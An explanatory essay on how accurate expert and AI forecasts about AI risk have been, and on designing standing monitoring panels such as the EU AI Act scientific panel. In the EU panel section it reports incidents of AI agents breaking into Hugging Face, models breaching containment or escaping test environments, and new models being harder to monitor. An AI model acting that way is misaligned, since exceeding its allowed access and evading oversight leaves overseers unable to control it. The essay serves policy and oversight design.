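A regulator choosing between an expert who puts a risk at 0.1% and one who puts it at 5% would like to know which has been right before. Nobody has a record of predicting AI catastrophes, but experts have made many forecasts about AI test scores, laboratory trials and company revenue since 2022. Enough outcomes are now known to start comparing how accurate the experts were.

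### The Brier score

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. For a yes-or-no question, it is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose Eva and Finn each forecast whether hackers will use AI to attack a certain hospital group this year, which they do, and whether a court will order a chatbot off the market, which it doesn't:

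| | Attack (happened) | Court order (didn't happen) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eva | 80%: (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 | 10%: (0.1 − 0)² = 0.01 | 0.025 |
| Finn | 60%: (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16 | 40%: (0.4 − 0)² = 0.16 | 0.16 |

A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Under this rule, forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they believe. If Eva believes that an event has a 20% chance, she can expect a score of 0.16 by saying so (0.2 × 0.8² + 0.8 × 0.2²), compared with 0.20 if she says 0% and 0.25 if she says 50%. However, scores are comparable only if people answered the same questions, because an expert who forecasts only near-certainties can score close to 0 without much skill.

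The score is almost useless for rare disasters. Suppose one expert puts the yearly risk of an epidemic at 0.3% and another at 1.5%, and the second is right. Each year there is a 98.5% chance of no epidemic, in which case the first expert gets the better score. Only after 46 years would the second expert be more likely than not to be ahead.

Organisers therefore have to judge experts on questions that resolve sooner. This makes some sense, because habits such as checking base rates should help with any forecast, and superforecasters have stayed accurate over several years of geopolitical questions. But someone can predict next year's test scores very well by extrapolating the current trend, without knowing whether that trend will lead to a catastrophe.

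### The 2022 tournament

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held between June and October 2022, 80 domain experts and 89 superforecasters made forecasts about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and tried to change each other's minds. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* reports that superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

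On AI, both groups expected much slower progress than occurred. The table shows the probabilities they gave to what happened on three tests of language models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI reached gold-medal level in July 2025:

| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
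| Gold at the Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups were too optimistic about green technology, and the experts were more so. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million.

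On these questions, the experts expected faster technical progress in both fields, which helped their accuracy on AI and hurt it on climate, a difference hidden by the overall tie. A panel that monitors AI should care more about the AI results, but there were only four AI questions, and rapid progress in language models probably affected all of them.

Individual forecasters in both groups easily beat educated members of the public, but they didn't beat a simple rule that predicted no change or one that extended the current trend. Many of the questions concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities, which suit such rules. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. That was enough to give weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but not that it beat the trend rule. Organisers should calculate both baselines for every question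 they score, because otherwise an expert who has merely predicted that little will happen can look skilled.

The correlations between people's short-term accuracy in the tournament and their estimates of the risks by 2100 were all close to zero. A regulator therefore can't settle the dispute between sceptics and worried experts by siding with the better short-term forecasters, because they are on both sides. Forecasting skill may still be useful over long periods, but nobody knows yet whose long-term estimates are right.

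### Forecasts of epidemic risk

In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reported forecasts from 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. They estimated the probability that people would accidentally or deliberately cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The specialists' median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a written test of laboratory problem-solving. The superforecasters' estimates were similar.

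Most participants didn't expect AI to do this well until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model did so by April 2025, within months of the survey. At least on this question, biology experts badly underestimated how fast AI was improving.

An expert who gives a 0.3% risk overall and a 1.5% risk with the new capability can't consistently give that capability more than a 20% chance of arriving in time, because 20% of 1.5% is already 0.3%. Its early arrival is therefore surprising, and the expert may revise both numbers, so the risk is not necessarily 1.5% now. Perhaps the capability is more dangerous than expected because other abilities will soon follow, or perhaps the test was easier than it looked and is weaker evidence about real laboratories.

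The specialists were more hopeful about countermeasures. In a scenario where AI gave half of non-experts a dangerous laboratory skill, their median risk estimate was 1.25%. It fell to 0.4% if companies protected their models against misuse and the law required sellers of synthetic genetic material to screen customers and orders. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* describes this as close to baseline. Nobody can check these numbers soon, but governments could test parts of the argument, for example by measuring how many suspicious orders the screening catches.

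### A trial that virologists predicted badly

Active Site, a non-profit organisation, ran a randomised trial with 153 novices in the summer of 2025 to find out whether AI helped them with laboratory work. Half could use the internet, and the other half could also use several language models. Each novice had eight weeks to complete three core tasks. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the share who would succeed at all three:

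| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (median) | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists (median) | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters (median) | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups. Almost everyone expected AI to help more than it did, and the trial found no significant difference between novices with AI and those without. The percentages correspond to about five successes without AI and four with it, so the trial's result is imprecise. But a 95% interval for the success rate with AI runs from roughly 2% to 13%, which excludes both the overall forecast of 27% and the superforecasters' 16%.

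The ranking of the three groups is much less certain. The strongest difference was between virologists and everyone else on the AI result, and its p-value was 0.065, slightly above the usual 0.05 threshold. Superforecasters' predictions did not differ significantly from those of the two expert groups combined. Parry and colleagues call the order of the groups robust because it held in more than 75% of simulated resamples, but it could have failed in nearly a quarter of them. One trial can't show that superforecasters are generally better at such predictions.

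The virologists also mainly misjudged the novices rather than the AI. They expected 30% of novices to succeed without any AI, which was too high, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner. Their median forecast with AI was 40%, and this ten-point increase was close to the superforecasters' eight. An organiser who looked only at the 40% forecast would conclude that virologists had overrated AI, and might ask them the wrong follow-up questions.

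Three months later, after learning the results, 65 of the 77 forecasters took a second survey. They had earlier estimated the risk of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion of damage. Now 26 lowered their estimates, 30 kept them the same and nine raised them, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The 15 people who had predicted the trial best (ten superforecasters and five biosecurity experts) had started at 0.18%, so once again the most accurate short-term forecasters differed little from the others in their views of the larger risk.

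This survey's original median of 0.3% was the same as the earlier survey's baseline, even though AI had by then passed the virology test that experts had said would raise the risk to 1.5%. The two surveys had different participants and slightly different definitions of an outbreak, and some respondents may not have heard about the test. Still, when a condition comes true, organisers should ask experts again rather than assume they have raised their estimates as they said they would.

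The trial tested models from mid-2025, so its result will not hold indefinitely. Repeating it would test the forecasters' predictions and help to update the risk estimate. They expected the success rate with AI to be 7% in a 2026 repeat and 11% in a 2030 repeat. They also said that their median estimate of outbreak risk would rise to 0.7% if a repeat found that 25% succeeded with AI and only 5% without it.

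### LEAP and the differences between fields

Forecasters in the 2022 tournament and the biosecurity surveys answered questions only once or twice. Members of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) have answered them every month since June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts, along with superforecasters and members of the public. The experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys and explained their forecasts in writing. The 277 experts who answered the second survey included 97 policy researchers, 63 computer scientists, 60 economists and 57 people from industry (LEAP, *Wave 2*, 2025).

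The four groups made very similar forecasts, and the differences between them were rarely statistically significant. Individual experts did disagree. On questions that let them express uncertainty, disagreement between individuals accounted for 51% of the total variation and each person's own uncertainty for 49%. But an expert's field did little to predict their forecasts. For forecasts of AI progress, replacing a computer scientist with an economist would probably not change a panel's average much.

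That finding is limited evidence about a panel with many disciplines. None of LEAP's four groups consists of doctors or lawyers, and most of the early questions were about AI's abilities and adoption. Economists and computer scientists may agree on how many people will use AI but know very different things about what it will do to wages. Everyone also read the same background information before answering, which may have made their forecasts more similar.

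LEAP's early forecasts of AI abilities were far too low. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* and Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compare some of them with what has happened since:

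| Question | Median expert forecast | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Score on the mathematics test FrontierMath by the end of 2030 | 75% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on the hardest problems of the coding test LiveCodeBench Pro in 2026 | 14% | 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025 |
| Longest software task, in human working time, that AI completes 80% of the time by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |

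The coding score is less precise than it looks. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's post pointed out that the test had only 15 such problems, so 33% means five correct answers. The last forecast was nearly overtaken while people were still answering the survey.

Forecasts about the use of AI were also too low. Todd reports that most panelists expected AI to assist with about 4% of work by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was 5.7%. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined yearly revenue by the end of 2026, but they had passed $100 billion by July. According to Todd, superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most. However, most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment.

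Checking forecasts before their deadlines makes experts appear to underestimate AI progress more often than they do. If an expert predicts a score of 33% by 2030, the forecast is proven too low as soon as AI reaches 50%, but it can't be proven too high until 2030. Organisers should therefore wait for a whole group of questions to reach the same deadline before judging whether the panel tends to forecast too low or too high. The FrontierMath miss is too large to explain this way, since AI passed the 2030 forecast about four years early.

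Some LEAP forecasts will never be scored. The organisers announced in advance that they would not resolve a question about how AI's impact on society by 2040 will compare with that of electricity or the Industrial Revolution, because the answer is subjective. Responses to such questions can still show what experts believe, but they can't be used to work out which experts to trust.

### A 20% chance and the Millennium Prize problems

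The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each of seven mathematical problems, and people had solved only one by 2025. In the second wave of LEAP, the median expert gave AI a 10% chance of solving or substantially helping to solve another by the end of 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. A quarter of the experts gave at least 50% for 2030, and another quarter gave 10% or less. On a stricter question, which required AI to work independently and the proof to appear in a peer-reviewed journal, 17 forecasters on Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) gave a 26.5% chance of a solution before 2030.

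Todd reports that AI solved one of the problems in September 2026. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of another, the Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's AI model Claude (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). The proof is in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

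About one in five events that a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 20% chance should happen, so a single such event doesn't refute the forecast. If the question resolves as "yes", a 20% forecast will have a Brier score of 0.64 and a 50% forecast will have 0.25. The event is 2.5 times as likely if the experts who said 50% were right as it is if those who said 20% were. Someone who had trusted both groups equally should now put about 71% on the group that said 50%. Showing that the 20% forecasts were miscalibrated would take many of them. If experts gave each of 20 unrelated events a 20% chance and ten happened, luck would be a poor explanation, since the chance of ten or more happening would be about 0.3% if the forecasts were well calibrated.

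LEAP's question depends on the Clay Institute as well as on AI. It resolves as "no" unless the institute credibly reports a solution, and a panel of five mathematicians may have to decide whether AI's help was substantial. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on LEAP, explains that the Clay Institute waits at least two years after publication before it accepts a proof. He therefore gave a 2% chance for 2027, 40% for 2030, and 80% for 2040. If he is right about the wait, the 2027 question will resolve as "no" even though AI did the mathematics in 2026, and his 2% forecast will score almost perfectly.

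The experts' written reasons are more useful here than their scores. Some who gave low probabilities cited the two-year wait, while others doubted that AI could produce the necessary new ideas. The proof shows that the second group was wrong about what AI could do, even if both groups gave the same probability. A regulator who wants to know about AI's abilities should score forecasts of when a computer-checked proof will appear and ask about the prize separately.

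### Too low on tests, too high in the laboratory

Experts underestimated how quickly AI would improve on tests and overestimated how much it would help laboratory novices. One explanation is that a test measures what a model can do alone, while the trial also depended on whether novices could ask the right questions and carry out the answers by hand. A panel that raises all its other estimates because its test forecasts were too low could therefore become less accurate.

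Revenue is an exception to the simple rule that AI advances quickly on tests but slowly in its practical effects. Epoch AI examined forecasts for 2025 from 421 people, most of whom had some experience in AI and thought it might have terrible consequences. Their forecasts were nearly exact on FrontierMath (40% forecast, 40.7% actual), too low on the cybersecurity test Cybench (62% forecast, 82% actual) and too high on the coding test SWE-bench Verified (88% forecast, 80.9% actual). But they expected three leading AI companies to have a combined yearly revenue of $16 billion, and the total was $30.4 billion. They gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from medium to high, which it did. They overestimated public concern, with a median forecast that 2% of Americans would name computers and technology as the country's most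 important problem, when only about 0.6% did.

People who expect very rapid progress can make the opposite mistake and overestimate its pace. The *AI 2027* scenario described AI taking over AI research within a few years. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) scored their own forecasts in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* and found that measurable progress was about 65% as fast as they had described. They later raised this estimate to about 75%.

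A panel should keep separate records of how accurately each expert forecasts AI's performance on tests, its use, its effects on what users can achieve, and the resulting harm. An expert's forecasts may be too low on one of these and too high on another, and a single average would hide both errors.

### What specialists are for

One reason for a government to pay for virologists, even if generalists forecast at least as well, is that generalists' forecasts depend on what specialists tell them. Mayland said that the biggest influence on his 2030 forecast was a public statement by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that the company might be about a year and a half from solving one of the prize problems. Most of Mayland's work was deciding how much to believe it. Without people who know the subject, a superforecaster has only base rates and trends to work from.

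Specialists are also needed to decide what to ask. Choosing laboratory tasks that would show a novice had become more dangerous requires a biologist, and recognizing which chatbot replies could lead to injury requires a clinician. The same people can explain why a risk might rise and what would stop it. A regulator needs those explanations to choose a safeguard, because even a perfectly calibrated forecast of 0.3% is not enough to decide whether to screen orders for synthetic DNA or restrict AI models.

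But this is a reason to consult specialists, not to use their probabilities. The virologists who knew most about the laboratory did worst at predicting what would happen there. They knew why the work is hard but still overestimated beginners. It would still be wrong to leave every forecast to generalists, because the tournament's domain experts gave AI's actual progress more than twice the probability that superforecasters did.

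The most defensible arrangement is for specialists to write the scenarios and explain the mechanisms, and for both groups to give probabilities after reading the explanations. The organisers can later weight the probabilities by performance if enough questions resolve, but that may take a long time. Suppose two experts' Brier scores differ by 0.02 on average, but the difference on a single question has a standard deviation of 0.2. The organisers would need about 400 resolved questions to show, at the usual level of confidence, that one expert is better.

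### AI forecasters against professionals

AI programs can answer hundreds of questions cheaply, which makes it much easier to build up a record. The forecasting platform Metaculus has compared them with ten of its professional forecasters in several tournaments. Both sides predict the same future events, such as how many cars Tesla will deliver, and the programs cannot see the professionals' answers. A negative score means that the team of leading programs did worse than the professionals:

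| Season | Programs' score against professionals |
|---|---|
| July to September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October to December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January to March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April to June 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The last two gaps are small enough to be chance. Wilson (2026) reports this for the summer gap in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. The spring gap, from 99 questions, had a 95% interval from −4.87 to 2.37, so either side could really have been better. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual program in the summer, down from nine in the spring.

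Results on other contests are similar. In July 2026, Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found several AI systems statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. But the superforecasters answered their questions in 2024 and the AI systems answered different ones later, so the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment for the difference in questions. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) raised another objection, which is that on some questions entrants see the current price on a prediction market, and that price already combines many people's forecasts. After a correction for testing 527 entrants at once, no entrant, human or AI, clearly did better than repeating that price.

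Results from live forecasting contests are more credible than claims based on old questions, which *AI forecasting in 2026* notes live tests have not reliably reproduced. De Neufville had argued that language models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions, but changed position a year later, in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), as programs took five of the top ten places in that summer's Metaculus Cup. De Neufville works with a company that makes one of those programs. In September, AI systems took the top two places in the cup, according to Agence France-Presse's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026).

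A panel on AI risk could reasonably add AI forecasters now, at least for questions that resolve within months. Nobody can score AI forecasters on rare catastrophes, just as nobody can score human experts on them. The panel should choose a few good forecasters, since a team of all 274 programs in the summer tournament scored −12.08, far worse than the best ten. It should also hide their answers until the human experts have given their own, so that the experts don't anchor on them, and avoid relying on a company's model to estimate the risks of that company's products.

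## Turning expert judgment into standing monitoring

The biosecurity specialists who put the risk of a human-caused epidemic at 0.3% in 2025 also said that one advance in AI would raise it to 1.5%. The advance came within months, but nobody was required to ask them again. A standing panel has written rules that require someone to do so.

Suppose the German health ministry wants to know how many hospitals will postpone operations because of ransomware. To monitor this risk, it would ask a panel the same question in the same words every quarter. It would also decide beforehand which events call for an emergency meeting (say, attacks on three hospitals in a week), what median forecast counts as alarming (say, more than ten hospitals), which official receives the forecast, and how soon that official must reply. Even an accurate forecast can change nothing if no named official has to respond by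 a deadline, and officials who set no threshold in advance can decide that any number is tolerable once they have seen it.

The EU's Scientific Panel has some of these features and lacks others.

### How the EU panel can raise an alarm

Article 68 of the EU AI Act establishes the panel. Its routine tasks, listed in the European Commission's *Call for expression of interest for the establishment of a scientific panel* (2025), include helping to develop model evaluations, advising on which models pose systemic risks and supporting national authorities. Its strongest power is the qualified alert, a formal warning to the AI Office. The European Commission's *Article 90* page and the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) set out the procedure:

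1. Members can start preparing an alert at any time, without a request from the AI Office.
2. They need reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level", or that it meets the Act's conditions for systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model has the necessary capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.
3. The alert must describe the facts, give reasons and name a contact at the company.
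4. At least a simple majority of the panel's members must support it.
5. The AI Office has two weeks from receiving the complete alert to use its powers or close the case.

Those powers include demanding documents, evaluating the model and requesting measures from the company. The Commission can also designate the model as a systemic risk, which gives the company duties such as reporting serious incidents (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, 2026). Before using its powers, the AI Office must inform the AI Board, which represents the member states.

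Panel members who suspect a danger may need documents that only the company has. The rapporteur, the member in charge of a task, can ask the AI Office to obtain them if at least a third of the panel agrees. The office has two weeks to decide and can refuse if it considers the request unnecessary or disproportionate. It makes sense that requesting documents takes fewer votes (20 of 60) than issuing an alert (31). But only the rapporteur and the two contributors to the task may see the documents, so at least 28 of the 31 votes for an alert must come from members who haven't read them. The Commission appoints the rapporteur, so members who start an alert themselves can't be sure that any of them will be able to request documents.

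Read literally, the majority rule requires 31 votes even if only 45 members take part. If a new model's biological abilities alarmed the panel's few biosecurity specialists, they would have to persuade more than two dozen people from other fields. The Commission set this bar because an alert can have serious consequences for a company. That is a fair reason for a high bar on formal alerts, but the EU could add a lower step, such as letting any five members send a confidential warning that the AI Office must answer in writing. Three members can already ask for a hearing with outside witnesses, but hearings are poorly suited to urgent or secret evidence because the chair may decline to pass on the request and the secretariat must publish the conclusions.

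The AI Office's duty to respond is also weaker than the two-week deadline suggests. The office can ask for more information, and the two weeks don't start until it arrives. The office must give the panel its reasons if it refuses a request for documents, but the regulation doesn't require it to give reasons for closing an alert. Experts receive pay only for tasks that the AI Office requests, so those who start an alert themselves would apparently work unpaid.

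### The panel's first six months

The Commission took almost a year to recruit the 60 experts, from the call on 16 June 2025 to the announcement of their appointments on 1 June 2026 (*AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). The AI Office's enforcement powers began on 2 August, days after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. The office's evaluation unit had 36 staff, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* gives a similar figure for AI safety staff across the whole office.

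On 9 October, the panel held a special meeting with Henna Virkkunen, an executive vice-president of the Commission. According to the European Commission, they discussed incidents in which companies had lost control of models, whether people can still monitor what models do, and AI that improves itself. The meeting took place more than ten weeks after the Hugging Face break-in, and 18 days after the UN's panel announced its brief on the same incident in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). Under the implementing regulation, no event obliges anyone to call an emergency meeting, though the panel could add such a trigger to its own rules of procedure.

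The panel then contributed questions to the AI Office's requests for information from OpenAI and Anthropic. The office asked about every case in which a model had breached containment, including whether it had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. It also asked about reports that new models are harder to monitor, as Uuk (2026) notes in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. When the panel first met in person, on 23 November, it was still deciding the scope of its initial work on evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation, weapons and loss of control.

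The Commission's account of that meeting mentions no qualified alert, and there is no public sign that the panel has issued one. An alert could stay secret, because the regulation doesn't clearly include alerts among the documents the secretariat must publish.

Once the AI Office was investigating the Hugging Face incident, an alert would have added little beyond a deadline for deciding what to do. Alerts are most useful for dangers that the office has overlooked. It is also unclear how much the office could have done. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from a testing environment. If it doesn't, the office could receive a well-founded alert from the panel about an unreleased model and have no power to act on it. The Commission should settle this question before the next incident.

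### Asking the same question again

LEAP shows what organisers can learn by repeating a question. In the summer of 2025, its members estimated how important AI will be by 2040 on a scale that runs up to 10. Level 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards. Electricity is at level 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. The Forecasting Research Institute asked again in April and May 2026 and reported these average levels:

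| | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 |

The first two rows cover only the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times. Nobody will score these forecasts, but they can show whether opinion is changing.

Individual forecasts changed much more than the averages did. About 15% of participants raised their forecast by more than one level, and 11% lowered it by more than one. If the changes roughly follow a bell curve, their standard deviation is about 0.9 levels. Even if only 150 of the 264 participants were experts, the standard error of the experts' average change would be about 0.07 (0.9 / √150), so their rise of 0.20 is unlikely to be chance. On a panel of ten, the standard error would be 0.28, which is too large to distinguish the same rise from chance.

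The same answers can also show a small change or a large one, depending on the measure. The experts' average rose by a fifth of a level, but the share who considered level 8 the most likely outcome rose from 38% to 53%. Organisers could truthfully tell a minister that experts have barely moved, or that most now see AI as the technology of the century, so they should choose their measure of change before the second round.

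Repeated questions need identical wording too. In the same survey, LEAP asked when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive. The main text of the institute's summary describes AGI as AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile, but a footnote describes it as AI that outperforms the best humans, which is a much harder standard to meet. If the next survey used the footnote's version, the median date could be years later even if nobody had become more sceptical.

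### A false alarm

A panel's average can also change because its membership has changed. Suppose six economists each put the yearly risk of a serious AI-assisted attack at 2%, and four biosecurity experts each put it at 10%. The panel will raise an alarm if its average goes above 6.5%. Before the next round, two economists leave and two biosecurity experts join. Everyone in each field gives the same answer as before:

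| | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Economists (2% each) | 6 | 4 |
| Biosecurity experts (10% each) | 4 | 6 |
| Average of all members | 5.2% | 6.8% |
| Average of the eight returning members | 6.0% | 6.0% |
| Average with fixed weights (economists 60%, biosecurity 40%) | 5.2% | 5.2% |

The plain average crosses the threshold although nobody has changed their mind. Either of the last two rows would have prevented the false alarm.

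New members can also hide a real rise in concern. Suppose everyone's estimate rises by half, to 3% for the economists and 15% for the biosecurity experts, but the panel now has eight economists and two biosecurity experts. The plain average is 5.4%, almost the same as in the first round, while the average with fixed weights is 7.8%.

Neither remedy is complete. Returning members can show how opinion has changed, but they may not represent the panel, especially if the most worried people have resigned. Fixed weights correct for the mix of fields but not for changes within a field, such as when a cautious economist replaces a bold one. Organisers should therefore ask departing members to answer one last round alongside their successors. This is easiest if about a third of the panel leaves each year. The EU's experts all serve the same two-year term, so if the Commission renewed few of them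 in 2028, most of the panel would change at once.

### Thresholds and near misses

Conditional forecasts can tell a panel what to watch for. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), LEAP's members estimated the probability of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. The median expert gave these answers:

| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
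|---|---|---|---|
| Slow AI progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid AI progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The institute describes this as a roughly fivefold increase in risk, which is right for 2050 and 2100. For 2030 the increase is 12.5-fold, and a body that has to act soon should care most about that date.

With separate forecasts for each scenario, organisers can also see why an overall estimate has risen. Suppose a panel gives rapid progress a 20% chance and, for simplicity, treats everything else as slow. Its estimate for 2050 is 0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 1% = 1.8%. If it later gives rapid progress a 50% chance, the estimate rises to 3%, although no one thinks either scenario has become more dangerous. Unlike the change in membership, this is a good reason for concern, and the regulator should check how fast AI is advancing rather than look for a new threat.

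A disaster is a poor trigger because it comes too late. The median expert gave a 62% chance that, by the end of 2050, AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. They also gave a one in four chance that such an event, if it happens, comes by 2031, which implies a roughly 16% chance of one by then. Forecasters thought the most likely causes were AI errors in critical infrastructure and cyberattacks. A panel could therefore set its triggers at much smaller failures of those kinds, such as an AI error that cuts off power to one hospital.

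Cybercrime losses are an obvious candidate for a threshold because the FBI counts them every year. Reported losses were $10.3 billion in 2022 and nearly $21 billion in 2025. The table compares LEAP's median expert forecasts with a simple trend in which losses keep doubling every three years:

| | Slow AI progress | Rapid AI progress | Doubling every three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $25 billion | $31 billion | $26 billion |
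| 2028 | $35 billion | $50 billion | $42 billion |
| 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion | $84 billion |

Total losses above $31 billion for 2026 would be a reasonable trigger for an emergency meeting, since they would exceed both the slow forecast and the trend. But $70 billion in 2031 would be weak evidence of rapid AI progress, because losses would pass that level if they just kept growing as they have since 2022. A panel should compare every threshold with a simple trend before adopting it.

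Real events may also narrowly miss a carefully worded threshold. LEAP's members gave a 50% chance that the United States, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended all foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. The suspension didn't count because Anthropic had already released the models. The institute was right to keep to its wording when scoring forecasts, but a monitoring panel would be foolish to ignore such an event. Panels should keep strict criteria for scoring forecasts and use broader ones to decide when to meet.

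### Language models between rounds

Even a quarterly panel may miss an important new model for three months. Simulated experts could help fill the gap. In the panels that Lorenz and Fritz built, one language model plays five experts with different backgrounds, including a malware analyst, a specialist in attackers' behaviour and a compliance officer. The model also acts as the mediator, summarising their answers between rounds.

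In Lorenz and Fritz's benchmark tests, panels of simulated experts built on GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 estimated an AI agent's hidden success rate. Their estimates were off by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average, compared with 12 to 20 points for guessing the average of the other agents' results. The simulated experts' ranges contained the true answer only 39 to 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark. The tests used only one round, so they don't show whether discussion between the simulated experts improves accuracy.

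Comparisons with people are harder to interpret. In the 2025 malware study, two human panels differed from each other by an average of 16.6 points. GPT-5.1 was within 5 points of one panel and Opus 4.1 within 13, but because the panels disagreed so much, coming close to one of them is not a demanding test.

A second comparison used the ransomware study *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. The simulated panels' medians were close to those of the nine human experts on probabilities but not on the number of attackers or attacks, where the human experts had also disagreed most. Both simulated panels also put the average ransom below the figure for attacks without AI. They had been told that 30% of victims pay and that those who do pay $550,000 on average. The question was about the average among those who pay, but four of the five simulated experts on each panel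 had started from $165,000, the average across all victims. Lorenz and Fritz found the mistake by reading the simulated experts' reasoning. They clarified the question and ran it again without having to reconvene a panel, as they would have with human experts. GPT-5.1's answers were then within 6% of the human median at every level of AI ability.

Simulated panels are also easy to update. When Lorenz and Fritz repeated a 2019 study of melting ice sheets, they added observations from after 2018 to the briefing, and GPT-5.1's estimates of sea-level rise fell by 11 to 28%. A regulator could likewise add each month's AI incidents to a panel's briefing. But nobody knows whether the estimates fell by the right amount. Before the update, the simulated panels' estimates for 2050 under high warming were about half the human median.

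Jackson and colleagues describe a workshop with 22 experts, some of whom objected that simulated experts are new and lack empirical validation. Participants still strongly wanted to test them, because few people understand both AI and a particular risk, and consulting those people is expensive.

The five personas are much less diverse than five people. In the ransomware comparison, personas on the same model differed by an average of 2.4 points before discussion and 0.5 points afterwards, while the same persona on two different models differed by 4.8 points before and 4.4 after. When Lorenz and Fritz replaced the security specialists in the malware comparison with five identical "superforecasters", the panels' estimates changed by only two to three points. Five simulated experts whose errors had a correlation of 0.95 would be equivalent to 1.04 independent experts. Using several models helps,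 but companies train their models on much of the same text, so two models may agree because they learned the same mistake.

No one has validated simulated panels on rare harms either. An AI agent's success rate on a benchmark is easy to measure, and a model's ability to estimate that rate well is weak evidence that it can tell a risk of one in 1,000 from one in 10,000.

A regulator could still use simulated panels for early warning. Each month, staff would give the panels the latest evidence and ask the standing questions. If the panels' risk estimates rose enough, the regulator would reconvene the human experts early, but it would never cancel a human round because the estimates were low.

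Changing the model could also cause a false alarm, since two models can differ by more than four points on the same evidence. The regulator should therefore store copies of two open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and keep unchanged. The open-weight models GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5 did about as well on the benchmarks as the two leading models. Before replacing a stored model, staff should run it and its replacement on the same evidence and record the difference.

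### A specification for a monitoring panel

The specification below is for a regulator that watches one group of related risks, such as AI-assisted attacks on hospitals. The numbers are starting points.

| Item | Rule |
|---|---|
| Recipient | One named official with the legal power to demand documents and restrict a model |
| Members | 30 experts, ten from each of three fields; a third leave each year after answering one round alongside their successors |
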